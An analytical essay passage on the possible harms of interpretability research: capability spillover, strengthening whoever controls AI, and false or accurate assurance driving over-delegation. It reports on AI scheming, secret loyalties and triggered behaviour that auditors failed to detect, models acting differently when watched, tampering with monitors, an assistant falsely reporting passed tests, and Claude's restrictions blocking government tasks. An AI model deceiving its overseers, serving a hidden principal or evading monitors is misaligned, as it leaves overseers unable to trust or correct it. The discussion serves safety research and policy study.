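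The average effect of many projects could still be negative even if most of them are beneficial. For example, nine ordinary projects might each bring the tools forward by 1 month and dangerous systems by 0.1, while one breakthrough brings the tools forward by 3 months and dangerous systems by 15. Together, the ten projects would bring the tools forward by 12 months and dangerous systems by 15.9. Hobbhahn and Chan think research findings really are this uneven. They suggest that a breakthrough on superposition could greatly improve understanding of language models but might also cut the computation needed to run them by a factor of ten. They warn researchers not to conclude from five harmless minor publications that a major one will be harmless too.

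The model leaves out several things, some of which make the test too easy to pass. When dangerous systems arrive a month sooner, lawmakers, security engineers and every other kind of safety researcher also lose a month, but only interpretability gets the gain. If the bottleneck is something else, such as companies not using the tools, having the tools sooner achieves nothing and the month is still lost.

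The argument also leaves out points in favour of the research. Interpretability tools can prevent some disasters even before they are adequate, as one safeguard among several. A lead for a careful company may be less dangerous than a lead for a careless one. And progress from understanding might produce systems that are easier to oversee than those produced by scaling and guesswork. Hobbhahn and Chan take this last possibility seriously but expect other developers would soon modify the new designs in ways that made them opaque again. A commenter on their post added that someone could build an AI out of well-understood parts and still not understand the AI as a whole.

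### How large is the spillover likely to be?

Most past progress in AI came from scale, high-level ideas and trial and error. Hobbhahn and Chan, who take the risk seriously, could name only two capability papers clearly influenced by interpretability work on particular networks. If that pattern has held, b is small for nearly every project.

Many findings also apply to only one model. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction for test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, they learned something useful about that model's safety tests but little that would help anyone design its successor. Shovelain and Mckernon accept this point, citing a study of how one small network does modular arithmetic. Stephen Casper, another researcher Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, adds that techniques that make networks more interpretable tend to make them perform worse.

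This doesn't fully answer Soares, who warns about what happens if the field succeeds. It does suggest that the danger lies mostly in general theories of how networks learn and represent information. The largest industrial teams have since moved some effort away from such theories, and their newer aims are closer to what the critics wanted, although a method for tracing the causes of bad behaviour can also be used to find the causes of poor performance.

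### Whether other safety work would do more

Segerie's other main argument is that most safety goals take less effort to reach with methods that don't look at an AI system's internals. This would hold even if interpretability had no effect on capabilities. In terms of the model, a project with b = 0 still wastes effort if the same researchers could have reduced the exposure more in another way.

For deception, Segerie's alternatives to interpretability included adversarial prompts, consistency checks on a model's answers, experiments on deliberately deceptive models, and training that keeps a model's reasoning in plain English. The most important alternative was reading the chain of thought. Segerie argued that the first human-level systems would have to write out part of any plan for a catastrophe, and put the chance that developers could rely on readable reasoning at about 60%. Fabien Roger,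 who had proposed the underlying hypotheses, put it at 20%.

Segerie wanted even more effort to go into governance: technical work to make regulation enforceable, tests for dangerous capabilities, and public explanation of the risks. With enough coordination, humanity could avoid building systems it can't control. Interpretability can't guarantee this, because a careless developer can ignore what the tools show. Yet newcomers kept choosing interpretability, which was the subject of 14 of the 16 final projects at one training course in June 2023. An organiser replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering skills.

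Later evidence supports parts of this view. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. Barez and colleagues note that one technique for tracing circuits can take thousands of GPU-hours on a model with 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. They advise funders to compare the expected safety gain with what the same money would buy elsewhere. The serious incidents of 2026 were also discovered mainly through behaviour and transcripts, much as Segerie predicted deception would be.

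But the argument about deception assumes that written reasoning will stay informative, and Lindsey's evidence on recent models counts against that. The argument for governance doesn't rely on this assumption.

Google DeepMind's team has partly accepted the challenge. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it says it will choose problems by comparative advantage, so it should leave a problem alone if others can solve it better without studying model internals. Defenders of more exploratory work reply that nobody can make this comparison for undiscovered problems, and that a broad understanding of models is the most likely way to find them. That is a fair point about science in general, but it would justify almost any research programme. Segerie has since become more optimistic about the field's progress but still thinks the essay was right about priorities.

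### Secrecy, publication and safer topics

Soares proposed a network of researchers from different organisations who would share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Soares also said that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with direct capability research, because publishing it openly does far more harm.

Hobbhahn and Chan suggested deciding case by case how widely to share research. Researchers would at first show work that could greatly advance AI capabilities only to a few trusted people, and would publish low-risk work widely. Hobbhahn and Chan rated foundational insights as the riskiest, work on probes as less risky, and another example of a known kind of circuit as hardly risky. Their main reason for caution is that researchers can publish a finding later but can't take it back. They also worried that if researchers publish their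 best tests for deception, companies might train models to pass them.

Secrecy slows safety research too, so it helps only if it reduces b by more than it reduces a. Barez and colleagues argue that dual use does not justify restricting interpretability research, because openness lets outsiders replicate results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. A company that keeps its deception probe secret may never learn that the probe responds to a reassuring tone. The commenter 1a3orn, replying to Soares, argued that tools get better because thousands of people use them, complain and make small repairs. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving 6 months sooner over five years if it meant that everyone could easily look inside their models. By the break-even test, this is a good trade if open development brings adequate tools forward by more than 6 months, which is plausible but hard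 to check.

Secrecy would also need the agreement of researchers at the companies that build the most capable models, where much of the leading research happens. An Anthropic researcher who keeps a finding from the public may still share it with colleagues who train Claude. Neel Nanda, who wanted a large academic field, thought barriers to sharing would do more damage than the spillover they prevented, and that beginners in particular worried too much about spillover. Nanda thought choosing what to research mattered more than choosing what to publish. Casper similarly thought that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it.

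Shovelain and Mckernon considered it safer to study what a model values than how it plans, because developers can use knowledge of its planning to make it plan better. They also preferred tools that explain models to people over tools that explain models to AI systems, which might use them to improve themselves. The distinction between these tools has become harder to maintain, since AI agents now carry out some interpretability investigations. Shovelain and Mckernon saw a risk in safety-minded researchers leaving the field to commercial researchers, but thought the loss might be small because commercial researchers already far outnumbered safety-minded ones.

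A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* also recommended research on models' values, arguing that an insight into values is more likely to help alignment than to make models stronger. This is probably the better choice if faster AI progress is the main danger. But people who learn to find and change a model's values can also make the model serve whoever controls it.

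## The view that interpretability strengthens whoever controls AI

Some people who worry about AI takeover also worry about what happens if humanity prevents it. If researchers learn to make AI systems do exactly what their controllers want, the controllers could use those systems to take power and keep it. Interpretability might then raise S and still do harm by lowering F.

1. Interpretability gives controllers finer tools for choosing what a model values and for checking that it obeys.
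2. A controller with obedient AI no longer needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and staff.
3. Other people can't easily take back power that someone holds in this way.
4. Therefore a small group could lock in its own values.

Only the first premise is about interpretability. The second and third apply to any method that makes capable AI reliably obedient, including ordinary alignment training. Anyone who accepts the whole argument therefore has reason to worry about most alignment research, and about interpretability only to the extent that it lets controllers do more than they could without it.

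### Choosing what a model values

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argue that whoever controls an AI system can already use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. Alignment means making AI systems follow human intentions and values, but the methods don't determine whose. Training that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. Ball and Hackemann accept that societies disagree about which restrictions are appropriate. They call it misuse when a controller violates internationally recognised human rights, or serves the private interests of a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision.

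They describe three stages at which a controller can intervene, with a political example of each.

| Stage | What the controller needs | Depth of the change | Reported political use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The full training pipeline and a great deal of computation | Fundamental, because the model never learns the missing material | Chinese companies remove text with keywords that conflict with "core socialist values" |
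| Further training | The weights and a moderate to high amount of computation | Persistent, though other people can partly undo it | China's internet regulator reportedly has companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party |
| Control at run time | Access to the running system and little computation | Superficial | Elon Musk's company xAI apparently changed the hidden instructions of its chatbot, Grok, to suit Musk's politics |

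None of these cases needed interpretability, but the last one suggests what it might add. One of Grok's new instructions was to be more "politically incorrect", and some of the updates led it to praise Hitler and deny the death toll of the Holocaust, which was widely noticed. Clumsy control tends to be easy to spot, which gives the public some protection. With finer tools, a controller might shift a model's opinions on only a few chosen topics, and users might never find out. Steering still has side effects, so this is mostly a worry about better tools than controllers now have.

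Interpretability may matter more for checking obedience than for producing it. A would-be dictator has much the same problem as a safety team, because a model that seems obedient may only behave that way while it is being watched. The dictator can't rehearse a coup very often, and the model might recognise a rehearsal. A tool that could establish how the model would act in a real coup would remove a good reason not to attempt one.

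Current tools can't establish that, just as they can't support a strong safety case. But a dictator may accept weaker evidence. If a safety team is only 90% confident that a model won't cause a catastrophe, it should not release the model, but people have attempted coups with much lower chances of success.

### Doing without other people

Obedient AI would help a ruler partly because copies of one model tend to behave alike. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, each of whom has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them go along is

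0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

Now suppose the ruler replaces them with 100 copies of a model, and there is a 5% chance that training left the model disposed to refuse. The copies share that disposition, so they will mostly obey or refuse together, and the chance that they all obey is about 95%. If the ruler's engineers inspect and correct the model, they might raise this to 99%.

The 0.6% figure is too low, because real officers don't decide independently. They watch one another and often join whichever side seems to be winning. But the example suggests that most of the danger comes from replacing people with copies, and that interpretability adds only a little. It adds much more if the ruler already has serious doubts about the model. Few plotters would risk prison or death on a model with a 50% chance of refusing, but many more might if inspection made them 99% confident it would obey.

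AI companies are already using AI to do some of their staff's work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still set the broad direction and make the most important decisions. Pistillo and colleagues are concerned about misaligned agents, but fewer employees would also mean fewer people who could notice and report an executive abusing the company's systems. AI research and development is done on computers, so Claude's share of it is weak evidence about how soon AI could replace police or infantry.

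Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from a group that studies how to improve the long-run future, draws on an analysis of AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They identify three dangers:

- AI systems could be loyal to an individual leader instead of an institution.
- AI systems could have loyalties that nobody can detect.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is very good at strategy, cyberwarfare or weapons development.

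Interpretability could make the first two better or worse. It has little to do with exclusive access, which depends on who owns the models and whom the owners allow to use them.

The essay also warns that democratic countries could become autocratic, even without a coup, once neither the economy nor the army needs human labour. People who can strike or refuse to serve have some bargaining power even where they can't vote, and they would lose most of it.

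### Why such power might last

Dictatorships have usually ended eventually, because rulers die, their heirs want something else, or the people who serve the regime stop believing in it. Advanced AI might remove these limits. Forethought argues that whoever runs the project that builds superintelligence must decide what to align it with. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say, including over changes to the AI's constitution (the written principles its developers train it to follow). If superintelligent labour then makes up more than 99% of the economy, the board may in effect control the world. It could share that power but would not have to.

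The lead could become permanent even without a war. Solar energy collected in space could be around a billion times what reaches the Earth, so a country or company that claimed resources in the solar system first might outgrow everyone else.

Interpretability could help a regime last by keeping its values fixed. Values normally drift from one generation to the next, but a regime that could inspect each new AI system and correct any departure from the founder's values might prevent this for as long as it liked.

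This premise is the most speculative of the three, and it depends heavily on the speed of AI progress. If progress is gradual, rivals a few months behind will have nearly equal systems and can resist, but if it is very fast, a lead of a few months could be decisive. A ruler with nothing left to fear might become more generous, though it would be unwise to count on that. How good such a future would be depends partly on one's moral views.

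### Secret loyalties

Someone who controls a model can hide whom it serves. A model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without telling the people who operate, audit or use it. Kwon and colleagues call this actor the principal in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, another ICML paper. The principal could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model.

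Secret loyalties vary in when they are active and in what the model does to serve them. One model might insert a specific flaw into software whenever it sees a certain phrase. Another might look for chances to help its principal in every conversation and decide for itself how to do so. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider the second kind much more worrying, but judged in June 2026 that models were not yet capable of it. They think triggered behaviour is already feasible. They are least concerned about systematic political bias, because standard tests can find it fairly easily.

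In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, which looked like a secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the ICML paper, reports that xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it didn't meet the definition of a secret loyalty, because nobody caused it on purpose. But an outsider who saw only the answers would have had trouble telling whether it was deliberate.

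The summary also describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open models from the Qwen-2.5 family to favour a principal under narrow conditions. Black-box auditors with a realistic amount of access could not distinguish these models from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew the broad structure of the loyalty. The models were built for the test, and nobody knows whether a broader loyalty would be as hard to find. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to hold controllers to account without looking inside their models.

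### How the same tools could limit a controller

Auditors looking for a secret loyalty have a more definite target than auditors looking for misalignment in general. They check whether one person or organisation has more influence over the model's actions than similar people or organisations do. For example, they could have a model assess several hundred bids for a contract, including a few from firms owned by the developer's chief executive. If the model favoured those firms, the auditors could switch off its representation of the chief executive and see whether the preference disappeared. They could then repeat the test with other well-known executives as controls.

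Nobody has shown that this would expose a well-hidden loyalty. A model stores a lot of information about famous people, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that this may be hard to distinguish from loyalty. A loyalty that depends on a narrow trigger may also leave little trace.

Interpretability could also help people verify that a model follows its published rules. Forethought suggests requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. A parliament would then want to know whether the army's AI would refuse. Testers can't stage a convincing coup, so evidence from inside the model could be particularly valuable. If the president and parliament both know that the model would refuse, and the president knows that parliament knows, the president has a strong reason not to attempt a coup, but a president who alone finds out can quietly order the developer to retrain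 the model.

Ball and Hackemann call for verifiable alignment, meaning that users can check for themselves which values a developer has given a model and which information it suppresses. They propose public benchmarks that work without the developer's cooperation, and they want developers to release information about their methods, data and model internals, at least to independent auditors. White-box methods could add to these benchmarks. If a chatbot gives no useful answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, a benchmark can record the failure, but a probe might help show whether the model represents the facts and withholds them, which would point to later training, or never learned them, which would point to filtered data.

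All of this helps mainly against hidden control. If a government openly requires models to support the ruling party, an audit only confirms what is already public. Kwon and colleagues suggest that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with open loyalties, but an autocracy can suppress all three. Ball and Hackemann note that the debate over public oversight has not yet produced an answer for cases where the state is the malicious actor.

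### If nobody could steer the models

If nobody can control highly capable AI, the result may be an AI takeover. People who make the lock-in argument sometimes overlook this and treat a free society as the only alternative to controllable AI. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship also has to compare it with a takeover, and many people would prefer the dictatorship. The argument is stronger where controllers could already prevent a takeover and better interpretability tools would mostly give them more power.

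Companies' imperfect control over today's models has had some benefits. Peter (2025), in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, notes that online communities have removed refusals from openly released models, and that the American company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek without its censorship. Cheaper methods of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) could let many more groups, such as a coalition of doctors who want accurate answers about vaccines, adapt models to their own purposes. Peter concedes that this may get harder as companies improve their control.

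Ball and Hackemann describe a similar argument, that some people might value jailbreaks as a kind of insurance, much as people in repressive countries use virtual private networks to get around internet censorship. If interpretability lets developers block jailbreaks systematically, as Amodei hopes, it will stop a terrorist who wants help with a weapon, but it could also stop a dissident who wants to read about a banned protest.

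Developers could instead use better tools to give models good values of their own. Forethought recommends work on value alignment as well as on keeping AI correctable and under control. A model that cared about constitutional government might refuse an unlawful order, even from the company that trained it. However, any method that can reliably produce such a model can probably also produce one that simply obeys. Controllers have a good reason to prefer obedience, since it lets them fix their mistakes later, but it would also help an ambitious controller gain power. Getting developers to build models with good values may therefore take outside pressure as well as better tools.

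### Access, independence and revision

Most interpretability methods need a model's weights or activations. If a company keeps these to itself, it can probe, steer and edit the model while its users can only ask questions, and every improvement in the tools widens the gap. If it publishes the weights, outsiders can use the same tools to look for hidden loyalties and undo censorship. But outsiders can also remove the safeguards against helping with weapons, so publishing everything could lower S. Supervised access for auditors would avoid much of that risk, but it requires the company's cooperation or a law. Banerjee notes in *Secretly Loyal AIs* that a loyalty may stay hidden just because a company's access policies keep competent evaluators away from the model.

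An audit also protects people only if the auditors don't depend on the person they might expose. If a model is secretly loyal to a company's chief executive, a report to that executive from the company's own interpretability team is of little use. Someone who can tamper with a model's training may also be able to tamper with the monitor that watches it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore advises governments to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate, and to buy AI from several suppliers. It advises companies to restrict access to the training pipeline, even for executives.

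Lock-in also depends on whether anyone can later revise the values a controller has chosen. Forethought proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, an international project to build a satellite network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started after five years, and these took effect four years later. Countries could likewise make the constitution of a very powerful AI expire unless renewed, although an expiry date would mean little if only the controller could enforce it.

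Good editing tools are also worth having because people may need to revise a model's values. If nobody could change those values, they would be locked in even if the model's makers had meant well, and people might discover in 50 years that the makers had been wrong about something important. A free society could correct its founders' mistakes with the same methods a dictator would use to correct an AI's drift. Lock-in depends less on how well people can edit a model than on whose agreement they need to do it.

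### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A legal dispute in the United States has made the power to shape a model's behaviour a national security question. Anthropic's contracts barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused this term. In March, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

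On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", partly by training it on a constitution, and that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. It also pointed to a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which had left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

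The law covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic argued that this meant sabotage by hostile actors. The majority read it to cover well-meant restrictions too, because the definition depends on what a company does and not on its motives. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology industry group, notes that in August a federal judge in California ruled the other way on a parallel designation, finding it unconstitutional retaliation. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

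The case is about training and contract terms, and interpretability played no part in the reasoning. It is relevant because each side wanted to decide what a capable AI system would refuse to do. Anthropic's refusal worked somewhat like an official's refusal to carry out a policy, and the department responded by finding other suppliers. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If every supplier gives in, this check on the government disappears. On the other hand, voters can remove a government, but they have no such power over a company that decides what their army's software will do.

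Better interpretability could have helped either side. Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". An independent inspector with access to the weights might be able to support part of that claim by looking for hidden triggers. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the majority's reply that Anthropic reshapes Claude's behaviour with each new version, and that the department can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". Inspecting today's weights can't reveal what a company will train into the next model. If the department had the weights and tools that could remove a restriction cleanly, it would not need to trust Anthropic or ask for its consent.

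## The view that assurance leads people to hand more over to AI

Interpretability could also do harm where nobody is trying to seize power. If a developer's tests suggest that a coding assistant is honest, a bank that uses it will probably give it more access and check its work less. This is delegation, which means giving AI systems tasks, authority or access that people had before. If the assistant is less safe than the tests suggest, the bank has false assurance. Even if the tests are right, the bank can be harmed by delegating so much that small risks add up, or so completely that it can't take the work back. Better tools reduce false assurance, but they don't stop people from delegating too much because of accurate results, and may encourage it.

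### How a clean result can mislead

Barez and colleagues think false confidence may be the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability. In their hypothetical example, researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and report finding no deception circuit, though there may be one in the other 70%. Nobody can yet measure coverage as a precise percentage, but if a circuit were equally likely to be anywhere, researchers who recognised every one they examined would still miss it 70% of the time.

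The same thing can happen with features. A safety team might study the 1,000 autoencoder features that look most relevant to malice, find that none of them contributes to deception, and conclude that the model is safer. The team would miss a feature that contributes to deception but has a harmless label.

Barez and colleagues warn against three confusions that make partial results look complete. One is treating reconstructed activations as reconstructed computation. A sparse autoencoder might rebuild the coding assistant's activations almost perfectly when the assistant reports that all tests passed. Researchers would then have a good record of what was active, but they could still be wrong about how the model produced those activations, and so about what it would do with a different log.

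People also mistake a sufficient circuit for a complete one. A few components may be enough to reproduce the assistant's false reports on every test example, while other components produce them in unusual cases or when researchers switch off the first set. A developer could therefore announce that it had removed the circuit for deception even though a backup pathway had started producing the same false reports.

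Finally, the label "concealment" may fit every text that activates a feature, even though the feature has no effect on what the model writes. A monitor based on that feature would then track something that plays no part in the model's lies.

Even careful research can produce incomplete explanations. In 2023 a team explained how small networks learn group operations, such as combining the rotations and reflections of a shape. A year later other researchers argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. These networks are much simpler than language models. To study a language model, researchers often use a simplified replacement built from features. The original may compute the same outputs differently, so finding no deception in the replacement doesn't rule out deception in the original.

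Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much of the model each result covers. For example, researchers could report finding no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores (estimates of how much each component influenced the output), instead of claiming that no such circuit exists. A bank's board would then see the qualification, though it could still ignore it.

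### What a clean result is worth

Take a company that thinks a new model has a 10% chance of scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues aims of its own while pretending to share its developers'. An internal test detects 70% of scheming models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The model passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is scheming anyway is

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 3.4%

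Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be schemers, and 30 of them would pass along with 855 honest models. A clean result therefore cuts the risk that a model is a schemer by about two thirds, from 10% to 3.4%. But someone who believes the test detects 99% of schemers will expect only one to pass, and will put the remaining risk at about 0.12%, which is 29 times too low.

| Share of scheming models the test detects | Risk that remains after a clean result |
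|---|---|
| 30% | 7.6% |
| 70% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.12% |

The false-alarm rate hardly affects these figures. If the test wrongly flagged 20% of honest models instead of 5%, the 3.4% would rise only to 4%. A developer who advertises a low false-alarm rate therefore reveals little about how reliable a clean result is. The detection rate matters much more, and it is harder to establish. A company could honestly report a 99% detection rate after testing only models that somebody had trained to lie.

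Whether the mistake does more harm than having no test depends on what the company would have done without the test. A company that releases a model only if it puts the risk below 1% would release none of the 1,000 models without the test, and none if it read the test correctly. If it believes the 99% figure, it releases 885 models, including 30 schemers. A less cautious company would have released all 1,000 without the test, so using the test prevents the release of 70 schemers, even if the company also believes the 99% figure.

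### Safety cases that only confirm a decision

Safety engineers have long experience with documents that give false assurance. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and engineers in that and other industries expect one to cover a system's whole life, from the first design choices to its retirement. Feakins and colleagues find that safety cases for advanced AI mostly argue, once a model is finished, that its developer looked for problems and found none.

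Feakins and colleagues compare the testing of AI models with the testing of aircraft engines. An aircraft is safe because engineers reduce the dangers at every stage of its design. Manufacturers also test the engines, for instance against bird strikes, but those tests are only one part of the evidence that the aircraft is safe. Even a good interpretability test of a finished model would be weaker evidence than a record of reducing dangers throughout its development. Interpretability might contribute more if developers used it earlier, to find out which training choices produce dishonest models. Feakins and colleagues don't accuse AI researchers of wanting tests that simply approve their models, and they consider the testing methods rigorous.

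### How accurate assurance can raise total harm

Now assume that the developer's figures are right and everyone reads them correctly. Harm can still rise, because

total harm = risk per unit of authority × authority delegated

Suppose a bank lets the assistant change ten of its systems without review, and each system has a 2% chance per year of a serious failure caused by the assistant. The bank should expect 0.2 failures a year. Better interpretability then helps the developer find and fix faults, which halves the risk per system to 1%, and the bank lets the assistant change thirty systems without review. It should now expect 0.3 failures a year, 50% more than before, because the number of systems tripled while the risk on each only halved.

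The bank may be right to accept this, since it gets three times as much work done. But its decision is harder to justify when failures harm other people. The bank pays for much of the damage if a failure stops payments for a day, but a failure that could contribute to an AI takeover puts everybody at risk, and the bank has little reason to consider more than its own share of that risk. People also tend to hand over low-stakes work first, so the extra twenty systems may be more dangerous than the original ten.

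Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, take this reasoning much further. They imagine a rock climber, four feet up and certain to fall, who asks for chalk. The chalk would only let her fall from higher, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones. They think some AI safety measures are like the chalk. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. If one is bound to happen, and failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, then a measure that postpones the first failure makes that failure worse.

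They don't object to all safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later. Fixing handles to the rock might also be a good idea, even though the climber would get higher, because she could grab them on the way down.

This argument depends almost entirely on failure being certain. In the formula, Cappelen and colleagues set the chance of failure at 1 and let only the damage vary. If a tool triples the damage from an eventual failure but cuts the chance of one to 25%, expected harm falls by a quarter. They reply that safety can't get good enough, because it depends on fallible people and institutions and because preventing harm takes precision while causing it doesn't. These are good reasons to doubt that the chance of failure will ever be zero, but the conclusion follows only if that chance stays near 1 or the damage keeps growing without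 limit. Extinction puts some limit on the damage, although Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI might do worse things to people than kill them.

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai (2025) makes a narrower argument that doesn't assume that disaster is certain. Some safety problems are "legible", meaning that company leaders and policymakers understand them and are unlikely to allow deployment until someone solves them. Others are too obscure for leaders to worry about. Solving a legible problem brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones, so Dai thinks such work may have little value for survival or even do harm. Dai considers making an obscure problem legible almost as good as solving it.

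Interpretability research can lead people to hand either more or less over to AI. A reliable lie detector would remove an objection to deployment that any minister can understand, which is that the AI might be lying, while a tool that finds faults nobody had thought of would give ministers new objections.

One commenter on Dai's post doubted that leaders delay deploying AI even when its problems are obvious. About a week after Grok praised Hitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. If leaders don't wait for solutions, solving a problem is good and doesn't speed up deployment.

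### Risk compensation on roads and racetracks

People who feel safer sometimes take more risks, which researchers call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The essay *Notes on risk compensation* points out that this can offset some, all, or more than all of a safety gain. It finds especially strong evidence of a large effect in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series.

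The effect is hard to find elsewhere. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* is a systematic review of 23 studies on whether cyclists who wear helmets take more risks. Eighteen found no evidence that they do, and three had mixed results.

A plausible reason for the difference is that racing drivers win by going faster, while most cyclists gain very little from riding dangerously. AI companies are probably more like the racing drivers, because they compete, profit from giving their systems more to do, and watch safety results closely. *Announcing the SPT model web app for AI governance*, a post about the trade-off between safety and performance, describes a hypothetical breakthrough that lets everyone align most AI systems at low cost. In that scenario, the systems companies deploy a few years later might be just as risky as before.

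An ordinary safety policy could produce this result. Suppose a company accepts a 1% yearly risk of serious failure from each system. Whenever a better tool lowers the risk, the company can widen the system's access until the risk is back at 1%. It has followed its policy, and its customers get more useful systems, but each system is no safer. A company that sets no limit and already gives its systems every permission they can use cannot widen their access further, so it would keep the whole safety gain. Better tools may therefore reduce accidents most at the least careful companies, provided those companies use them.

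### Losing the ability to take decisions back

In the bank example, harm comes from systems that fail. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that remains even if every AI system follows its instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people, which Kulveit and colleagues think matters more but is easy to overlook because it has always been true. For over a century, about 60% of America's economic output has gone to labour. If AI does most of the work, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people and may drift away from what people want without anyone planning it.

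States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, which gives some idea of how this might go. Redistribution wouldn't necessarily fix the problem. People who live on payments from a government that taxes AI companies may be comfortable, but they would have lost their economic leverage over the government, which would now have leverage over them.

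Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this process, and interpretability isn't part of their explanation. But interpretability could weaken one of the remaining reasons to keep people in charge of important decisions, which is that nobody can be sure what an AI system will do. If good tools settle that doubt, a manager who wants to keep human reviewers will have a harder time justifying the cost.

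Each step in handing work to AI could be sensible. Say the bank has ten engineers who review the assistant's changes, and accurate audits show that the assistant makes fewer mistakes than they do. The bank moves eight of them to other work. Students see that the jobs are disappearing and train for something else, perhaps years before AI can do all the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". The professional body that examined reviewers closes, and the regulator replaces its inspectors with an AI system that is also honest. Ten years later, the bank dislikes the direction its systems are taking, or its supplier changes the terms. By then the bank has nobody who can do the work or teach it.

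How bad this would be depends on how far it goes. People might stay rich while having less and less say in what the economy produces and how governments act, which would mainly lower F. More extreme versions would threaten S, because AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many couldn't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues regard permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe in itself, because humanity would have lost control of its future.

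Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In real societies people notice what is happening, argue about it and organise against it, so a trend may split or reverse. Jedlička adds, borrowing a military historian's phrase, that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would coordinate to stop the process, but argued that companies could use their growing wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that were supposed to restrain them.

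Jedlička is probably right that the slide isn't inevitable. But people resist only if they believe something is wrong, and Jedlička stresses that they respond to how they interpret AI as well as to what it actually does. A long run of accurate audits could therefore weaken resistance by reassuring the public. Each audit would show that a particular system was honest, but none would test whether people were losing control of the institutions that used it.

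### What would happen without the assurance

Defenders of interpretability can answer that competition will lead people to hand more over to AI anyway. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect firms that insist on close human oversight to fall behind. Anthropic already lets Claude lead a good deal of its AI research and development, although nobody can yet make a strong safety case for a model based on its internals.

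If the bank would have put the assistant on thirty systems anyway, the tool halves the harm, from 0.6 failures a year (thirty systems at 2%) to 0.3 (thirty at 1%). The tool does net harm only if the bank would otherwise have put the assistant on fewer than fifteen systems, since fifteen at the old risk also produce 0.3 failures a year. So only the delegation that an audit causes counts against interpretability, not all the delegation that follows one.

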